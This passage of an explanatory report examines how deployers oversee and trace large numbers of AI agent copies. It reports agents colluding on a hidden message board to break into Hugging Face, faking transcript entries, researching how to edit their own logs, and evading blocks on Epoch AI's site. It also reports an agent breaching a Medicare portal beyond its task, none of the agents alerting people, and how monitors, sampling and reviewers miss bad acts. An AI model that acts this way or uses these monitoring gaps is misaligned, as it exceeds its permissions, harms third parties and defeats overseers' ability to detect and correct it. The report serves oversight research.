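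Few agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In a search of about 1,300 agents' records, the investigators found that three to six agents had considered alerting a person and none had done so.

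### How long it took people to notice

OpenAI had seen signs of the behaviour weeks earlier:

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an earlier message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage, find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut the service down |
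| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity in a later ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | Staff connect OpenAI's agents with the attack |

OpenAI made the connection twelve days after the first message on the July board. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff had seen agents communicating in May and again in June, but OpenAI's listed findings for 5 July concern only the takeover of the service.

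The investigation afterwards involved too much material for people to read. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agents' records, many of them millions of tokens long. If the records averaged two million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied.

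Those reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading, though they saw no instance of this. Agents had also faked entries in at least 96 of the records, apparently all as small experiments. The investigators checked whether they had the right records by tracing 100 random messages to their senders, and estimated that the agents in their set accounted for over 95 per cent of the activity. The participant count is therefore fairly reliable, but the explanations of why agents acted are less so.

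OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and gave them their data. War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, objects that outside scrutiny began only after the company had detected and framed the incident. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's own report.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

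*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a common goal. Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. All three occurred on the message board.

The agents often failed to coordinate in ordinary ways. They duplicated each other's work and overwrote shared files. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

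The agents came into conflict because each still had its own task to pass. The group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, and agents with little budget left came under pressure to agree. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours, and another urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". It seems to have gone ahead.

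Better communication reduces miscoordination, but it also makes collusion more effective. The attack was collusion, and the signatures and the rules for objecting helped the agents work together to deceive a test and break into a company. A deployer that wants its agents to cooperate on legitimate work can't simply train away their ability to cooperate.

There are some signs that agents collude more easily because they are copies of one model. Two agents separately came up with the idea of a personal mailbox within about five hours, and agents with identical tasks sought each other out and formed teams. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined as well, so identical weights weren't necessary. OpenAI suspects that its own training led to the collusion. It had rewarded models for collaborating through an official tool, and some had learned to improvise channels when the tool was missing. In one of the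 research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. Nobody has run the same test with a mixture of unrelated models, which would help to separate the effect of sameness from the effect of training.

The attack is also a poor guide to how often agents collude. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6 per cent used the board. Most of the rest probably never found it, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. Nearly all the agents active on the board during the attack took part.

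Communication doesn't make a group more accurate, either. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies show each other their estimates and revise them over three rounds. The spread of answers within a group shrank by 93 per cent, but the error the copies shared hardly changed. So an overseer who sees thirty agents reach agreement has learned little about whether they are right.

### One test and one repair for every copy

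Shared weights also make some of an overseer's work easier. If a deployer tests a model 10,000 times, the results apply to every copy that has the same weights, instructions and tools, whereas a firm can't learn much about one human clerk by testing another. When the bookkeeping company finds out about the credit notes, it can add one sentence to the system prompt, and every conversation that starts afterwards will include it.

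After the attack, OpenAI measured the effect of such a change with a new test of how often a model tries to take over systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. No human organisation could change the behaviour of thousands of people so much by giving them new instructions. But OpenAI was testing its own model on one set of tasks. And if use grew tenfold a year, two years of growth would cancel out a hundredfold improvement.

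A problem can persist in the copies' weights or in material they have stored elsewhere, so a repair that addresses only one can miss part of it. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that had held the earlier message board, erasing all the messages. Agents had built a new board within about two days. The research model had been in training while the old board existed, and training had reinforced the habit of using it, so deleting the messages did not remove the habit. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, with different weights, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service.

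Using several models would limit the damage from any one fault. Suppose a deployer splits its 10,000 daily tasks equally between two models, each with a serious fault that appears one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, a bad day would have about 510 failures instead of the 1,010 with one model, but there would be twice as many bad days. The standard deviation of daily failures would fall from 32 to 23. Real models share many of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller, and the deployer would have two models to test and repair.

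## How monitoring capacity compares with the volume of activity

A deployer can fix a fault in every copy with one change, but someone has to notice the fault first. Noticing it gets harder as the copies do more, because the number of people checking them grows slowly, if at all.

### Approving every action

The amount of review work follows from three numbers:

reviewers needed = agents × actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

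Suppose each of the bookkeeping company's eleven agents takes one action a minute, such as opening an invoice or writing a ledger entry, and a person needs two minutes to check it. The company then needs 22 full-time reviewers to check everything. If the first agent starts another hundred sub-agents, the company needs 200 more reviewers within seconds, for a total of 222.

If the company has one reviewer and requires her approval for every action, the eleven agents can take a total of 30 actions an hour instead of 660. Adding agents only lengthens the queue. To approve all 660, she would have to decide on each in about five seconds. Requiring a person to approve every action therefore either slows the agents to human speed, which removes most of the reason for having them, or turns approval into a formality.

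Managers of people have a related limit, called span of control, which is the number of subordinates one person can supervise. A manager with ten clerks doesn't watch every entry they make. She checks finished work, learns whose work needs checking, and relies on the clerks to bring her their problems. The span for agents also depends on how much of their work a person looks at:

agents per person = 60 ÷ (reviews per agent each hour × minutes per review)

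| What the person reviews | Reviews per agent each hour | Minutes per review | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only changes to the ledger | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| The result of each five-hour task | 0.2 | 10 | 30 |
| A random 1% of actions | 0.6 | 2 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but the trade-off would be the same with any realistic ones. A person can supervise a hundred times as many agents by reading a hundredth as much of what each one does. Over a tenth of researchers at OpenAI run at least sixteen agents at once. A researcher who did nothing but monitor sixteen agents could give each one less than four minutes an hour.

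Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, expects people to run hundreds to thousands of agents and to "monitor by exception", which means looking only when something seems wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that nothing in his description checks whether anyone understands the work. Monitoring by exception also requires someone to report the exceptions. Human clerks often do, but investigators of the Hugging Face attack found no agent that had alerted a person.

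### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence of what happens to review when output grows comes from software development. Programmers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

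| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI software | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request was also larger, so the number of lines per reviewer rose perhaps 3.5-fold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

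The percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, and nearly all the remaining pull requests were left to software or approved without comment.

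The drop in human review did no visible damage to code quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have been good. The researchers warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and changes that make a program harder to maintain, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new programs. Developers chose how much to use AI, so the size of its effect on their output is uncertain.

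Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that developers may adopt AI reviewers because they have more pull requests to get through. In the paper's survey, 79 per cent used AI to help them understand a change, and 13 per cent used it to decide which pull requests needed their attention.

Open-source projects show a milder version of the pattern. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in a fixed set of projects. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, even on work with no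 sign of AI use. The total number of comments may still have risen slightly, because regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code.

### Checking a sample

If people can't read everything, they can read a random selection. When a deployer checks a share s of all actions, its chance of catching an agent that commits k bad acts is:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

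At a sampling rate (s) of 1 per cent, an agent that commits a single bad act has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. The chance of being caught at least once rises to 63 per cent for an agent that commits 100 bad acts and 95 per cent for one that commits 300. Sampling therefore works against repeated bad acts but gives almost no protection against a single disastrous one.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every bad act they see. If they miss half, the chance of catching the agent with 100 bad acts falls from 63 to 39 per cent. The formula also assumes that the deployer samples individual actions rather than whole agents. If it picks 1 per cent of its agents and reads everything they did, it has only a 1 per cent chance of reading that agent's record. But an isolated action can be hard to judge, because deleting a file, for example, may be what a user asked for twenty steps earlier.

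Because the copies have identical weights, a deployer that finds a mistake in one can correct it in all of them. If a hundred copies each make the same mistake once, a 1 per cent sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of the mistakes. But if the review team stays the same size as activity grows, a fault will occur more times before the team finds it. A team that checks 1,000 actions a day will take ten days on average to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 actions, whatever the total volume. By then, the fault will have occurred about 1,000 times if the copies take one million actions a day, and about 10,000 times if they take ten million.

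The trouble with single acts matters for the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that a company's ordinary oversight of its staff stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so an AI system would have to be as good as those people at avoiding detection.

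*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team's review of the argument, concludes that this premise rests on an intuitive analogy. It cites two accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

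Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate, hidden wrongdoing. But neither case required skill at concealment, and a random check the next morning would have come too late to prevent Knight Capital's loss. The analogy weakens further as agents multiply, because oversight that works for one employee depends on a certain amount of attention per person, and each agent gets less.

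### Automated monitors and false alarms

Monitoring software, often itself a language model, can read every action and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, ten of them bad, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day it would pass people about 10,000 harmless actions along with nine bad ones.

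| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless actions. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 830 hours a day, which is work for about a hundred full-time reviewers. Checking a random 1 per cent of the same actions instead would take about a thousand reviewers, and the sample would include one of the bad acts only every ten days or so.

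If the volume of actions grows tenfold, the company needs either a thousand reviewers or a monitor that raises a tenth as many false alarms per action. It could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more bad acts. It could also have a second monitor examine the alarms. If the second monitor passes on 90 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, reviewers receive about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, which take nine hours to review. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both run on the same model, the second may make the same mistakes as the first.

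A deployer can also let the agent indicate which of its answers a person should check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a level of confidence with its answer, and a rule based on that confidence decided which answers went to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To show on new cases that the system and its reviewers together met a target of 76 per cent, clinicians had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

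For 10,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 960 reviews between models that would rank as equal on accuracy. To work out how many reviewers it needs, a deployer therefore has to measure how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The target of 76 per cent is low, since it allows almost one answer in four to be wrong. The method also fails where the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and a fault in the weights can make every copy give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

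### What AI monitors cost

Dean estimates how much computing power monitoring needs with what he calls a "very rough heuristic". He assumes that the monitor reads half of the models' input and output, and that it needs a tenth as much computing power as they do to process the same amount of text. Monitoring then takes 5 per cent as much computing power as the models use. A company running agents on 100,000 chips would need another 5,000 for the monitor.

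Dean puts monitoring at 2 to 4 per cent of all the computing power of a leading AI company. His rule gives a little under 2 per cent for 2024 to 2026. For 2027 it gives only about 1 per cent, but his table lists 3 to 4 per cent, and he doesn't explain the difference. Either way the share is small, and a company can add monitors as fast as it adds agents, though it can't add people to read the alarms that fast. The estimate depends mostly on how little computing power the monitor can use, because a monitor that read everything and used as much as the agent would double the total needed to run the agent.

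Some evidence suggests that a cheaper monitor can work. In experiments described in OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o monitored o3-mini, a more capable model, as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o could effectively detect when o3-mini cheated to get a good score by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. In the bookkeeping example, the ledger shows only that an agent deleted an entry, but the agent's reasoning might show that the deletion was meant to hide a mistake. Reading the reasoning also gives the monitor more text to process.

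OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and checks both actions and reasoning for behaviour such as attempts to bypass security controls. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor reviews tens of millions of interactions. Customers also use GPT-5.4, so this monitor may cost more relative to the agents it watches than Dean assumed.

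The monitoring system was in place by March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. It may never have checked the attacking agents, because they were taking a cybersecurity test rather than working as coding assistants for staff. A catch rate of 90 per cent applies only to the actions a monitor checks.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million records

Anthropic has had two large monitoring gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters against biological-weapons misuse did not run on conversations with contractors who rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so none of the roughly 133 million exchanges reached a reviewer through the usual channel.

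The second gap was in the review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic had found three break-ins. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to ask whether Anthropic could confirm that these were the only ones. While gathering records to share with METR, the company discovered that it had overlooked a batch of test sessions, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had felt pressure to publish quickly, had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and had accepted Claude's claims merely because Claude said it believed them.

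Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is 1.9 per cent, about twenty times the alarm rate in the example above. One person spending five minutes on each flagged record would need about 380 working years, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the work. Anthropic confirmed the four known incidents and found no others as serious.

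Finding all four known incidents is only partly reassuring. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, so the result is weak evidence of how many unknown incidents the search could have missed. The search also took place months after the events, so it could help Anthropic identify whom to notify but couldn't prevent the incidents. And Claude was looking for its own misconduct, so it may have missed kinds of misconduct it doesn't recognize. Anthropic has since given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

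### Tired reviewers and shared blind spots

In the example with ten million actions, each of the hundred reviewers closes about 96 alarms a day and sees a real one roughly every twelve working days. After a thousand false alarms, a reviewer may well start dismissing alarms on sight. If the reviewers recognise only half of the real alarms, the company catches four or five of its ten daily bad acts, even though the monitor flags nine. People can also look into a real alarm and let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

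*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, describes other ways oversight can fail. Overseers may miss a wrong output, notice one but intervene badly, or introduce an error by overruling a system that was right. The researchers think the worst arrangement is to make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, because everyone else then believes that someone is in control. A reviewer who has five seconds for each approval is in roughly this position.

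Over time, people may also lose the ability to judge the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worry that something similar could happen inside a company, where staff who rely too much on one model could weaken the checks on its successor.

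There are partial remedies. Bodkin and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the machine's advice more carefully. They also describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether its monitoring catches the attempt. The company could then measure its catch rate instead of assuming one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer who corrects single outputs from one who studies a system's behaviour over weeks and has it retrained or redesigned. The second overseer's workload depends much less on volume, because a chart of ten million actions takes no longer to read than a chart of ten thousand, but such a chart won't show a single bad act.

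Monitors that share the blind spots of the models they watch are harder to deal with, because an average catch rate can hide the problem. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of bad act, and the monitor always catches nine of them and never the tenth. Its catch rate is 90 per cent, but a hundred acts of the tenth kind would raise no alarm. If it instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each act, it would miss two in a row only 1 per cent of the time. A monitor from another developer should help, though different models also share many errors. It is also useful for people to read a small random sample, even when the monitor checks everything. A 1 per cent sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of those hundred acts.

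### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people responsible for the work instead of its output. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of AI research at a company, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains models. Agents may have done most of the work in hundreds of separate runs. The people responsible have to explain, in a meeting called at short notice, how the research works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to display the work but not to answer questions. If they can't explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until they can.

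If the responsible people don't understand a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such project. If they don't understand one project in twenty, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The auditors could do 17 in three months, and the number needed doesn't rise when agents produce more. Audits on this scale can detect a general loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single project that nobody understands.

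Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections to the idea:

- Nobody fully understands how a large neural network produces its behaviour. The audit therefore doesn't ask about that. It covers the design, the code, the research process and the results, which research teams have traditionally been able to explain.
- Staff could become scapegoats for systems that they can't really control. The proposal makes understanding a collective duty of the team and forbids punishing individuals for a failed audit.
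- Teams might cram. The short notice and the auditors' follow-up questions should make this difficult, and the auditors assess what people understood when they approved the work.
- Companies that pay or choose their auditors could press them for good results. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company can't select the strongest protection.

Some researchers want to automate AI research fully, with AI systems checking one another and no human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such checking to be adequate, and that people should keep understanding the work until someone has. But if agents produce research faster than people can learn to explain it, a company that takes the audits seriously has to slow its agents down, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors without audits.

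No AI company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot, which could test whether auditors can grade staff's understanding consistently. The pilot would not require a company to hold back a release, so it could not test whether a company would do so when its staff failed the audit.

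## How an act is traced to a copy and to the people behind it

Once somebody notices a harmful act, an investigator has to find the running copy that committed it, the instructions that copy was following and the person who started it. Investigators usually work backwards from the damage, which is possible only if someone kept the right records.

### From the damage back to a person

Suppose one of the bookkeeping agent's ten sub-agents can't find an invoice. It guesses the password to the supplier's customer portal and downloads other customers' invoices as well as the one it needed. The supplier's access log shows a login, a time and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. An investigator has to answer five questions to trace that login to the employee who asked for the invoice check.

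| Question | Record that answers it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which address and account? | The supplier's access log | Another service relayed the request, or the account was stolen |
| Which deployer? | The registered holder of the address; sign-up details | False details, or an address that many customers share |
| Which running copy? | The deployer's log of tool use, with a label for each copy | All copies use one credential, or nobody kept the log |
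| Which agent started it? | The parent's label and the brief it wrote | Parent and sub-agent run at different companies |
| Which person? | The user's login and original request | Colleagues share a login |

If each answer is available 90 per cent of the time and answers go missing independently, the investigator gets all five in about 59 per cent of cases (0.9⁵).

The supplier can identify the software company from the address, which belongs to the company's server. All 50 running copies send their requests from that address, so only the company can find out which copy sent this one. If the company gave its eleven agents one shared credential for outside services, and its log records only the credential, the log doesn't show which of them sent the request. The model's developer can't help, because the company downloaded the weights and runs them itself. The sub-agent has also finished its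 task by now, so its reasons for guessing a password are recorded only if the company saved its text.

A careful deployer can keep better records of its agents than any firm has of its clerks. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail. But the agents must not be able to change those records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The software around the model should therefore write the log and store it where the agents have no access.

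Attackers can block tracing at the first step. In late October and early November 2026, someone used AI agents to look for credentials at Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 addresses of proxies, machines that relay other people's traffic. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once.

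Perplexity learned this because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files open to the public on its own server. The files included the attack software's records of each task and identified two other companies that the agents had broken into. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests* quotes Perplexity describing the pattern as one operator prompt followed by hundreds of self-directed tasks. To trace one of those tasks back to the human's prompt, an investigator therefore needs a record of every step between them.

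### What outsiders can infer

Without access to a deployer's logs, investigators have to compare patterns. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined public records from a service that opens web addresses to check them for threats. Agents had sent requests through it to get around limits on their internet access, so the requests would have reached websites from the service's address instead of the agents' own.

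Researchers at Transluce found three attempted break-ins at public data providers. They attributed two to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. For example, one distinctive technique almost disappeared from the records on the same day as the group's activity on a public wiki. Similar evidence was not enough in another case, where Transluce found attempts against a Canadian government archive but said it could not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

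Comparing patterns can identify a company, but rarely a particular copy or the person who started it. The wiki group left about 18,000 posts, in which the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki) explains that the agents' written reasoning stayed inside OpenAI, so outsiders could only guess at their motives. Some posts are lost for good because the wiki does not keep edits of 64 characters or fewer and someone deleted the pages.

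### The Medicare breach

In the best-documented case of 2026, the trace led from the developer's records to the victim, rather than the reverse. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

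| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent fails to get non-public data from a government health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email |
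| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September (23 September in the US) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

The weakness stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 before telling the agency. The Australian side took the last five days to close the weakness, after OpenAI wrote to an address for public tip-offs that the agency's staff checked once a day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials.

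Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted its initial responses "fell short". Services Australia began to investigate only after it saw OpenAI's email, so better labels on the agent's requests would probably not have exposed the breach sooner.

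Other organisations found such activity only after they had a reason to look. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after the other incidents and found edits by OpenAI's agents, according to a foundation statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face detected its intruders, but OpenAI's involvement became public only on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

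### Forty agents on Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI noticed agents on its website while they were still active but couldn't tell what they were. They came from an October 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Trajectory Labs had told the agents to find the official answers to maths problems that don't exist, and never to give up. It wanted to see whether an impossible task would lead them to break rules.

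On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's site for administrators' passwords and private test records. Epoch AI saw the traffic and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report. Some messages carried the names of real Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs had not asked for permission beforehand.

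The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents realised that they were on a copy and found the real site's address. When the address they were connecting from was blocked, one agent switched to a different address. When a further barrier prevented direct connections, an agent reached the site's public pages through an outside service that reads web pages for its users. A log of addresses would therefore have shown at least three apparent sources for one experiment.

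Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI says it did not verify this independently. Even if Epoch AI had known the model from the start, it would have known only to contact Google, but the people who could read the transcripts and stop the agents worked at Trajectory Labs.

### Why a model's name is not enough

A popular model may have a million copies running at once. If each sends one request a minute to an outside service, together they send almost 17,000 a second. A victim who knows only the model and the exact second of an attack therefore has almost 17,000 copies to consider, unless the deployers also recorded where each request went. A service that tries to stop the attack by blocking the model's name shuts out all million copies. The name is also easy to fake because, as Chan and colleagues note, any attacker can put it in a request.

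Behaviour doesn't identify a copy either, because the same prompt can lead one copy to take different actions on different runs, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity technology for agents. Access tokens, the long passwords that software uses to log in to a service, identify a user or device at one service only. An agent that uses ten services may have ten tokens, and nothing in them shows that they belong to the same agent.

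Accounts can also greatly outnumber the people behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. A few days later, the security company Wiz gained access to its database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register or check that they were AI systems. The 1.5 million is therefore a count of registrations, and far fewer agents may ever have run. A record that connects each account with its owner is the useful one for an investigator.

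### What an identifier contains and who issues it

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each running copy. It has two parts, a unique label and a set of attributes, which are facts about the copy or links to them. The label consists of a system identifier, which all copies of a system share, and an instance identifier, which belongs to one copy. The password-guessing sub-agent might have this ID:

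| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | bookkeeper-3:48210 |
| Deployer | The software company, with a contact address |
| Documentation | Link to a description of the system and its safety tests |
| Past incidents | Link to a database for this system |
| Started by | bookkeeper-3:48199 |
| Has started | None |

With this ID in its access log, the supplier would know whom to call and which copy to ask about. The software company could follow the "started by" entry to the parent agent and then look up the employee in its own records, so the ID doesn't have to include the employee's name.

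The deployer issues the IDs. Making unique labels is easy, because a computer can generate them at random. If the labels are 128 bits long, the chance that any two in a trillion are the same is about one in 700 trillion. It is harder to decide when a copy counts as new. Chan and colleagues suggest these rules:

- A conversation that a user saves and reopens keeps its ID, because its history still matters.
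- When a user regenerates an answer and continues both versions, each gets its own ID with a link to the original.
- A system that combines several running copies gets a new ID with links to its parts.
- A model that a customer has trained further gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one.

These rules work only for changes that the deployer can see. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new window, the deployer sees what looks like an unrelated copy. A user can also write software that combines the answers of two copies without the deployer learning that they belong to one system. The deployer could search a user's conversations for similar text, but Chan and colleagues consider such intrusive methods suitable only where the stakes are high.

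The links between IDs matter most when sub-agents run at several companies. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent starts sub-agents at different deployers to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might identify both without IDs by tracing IP addresses, though this would take longer.

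Chan also worked on two related papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats identifiers as one of three measures, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. More intrusive versions of each measure provide more information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let it monitor or restrict one program without affecting the others.

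### Checking and withdrawing an identifier

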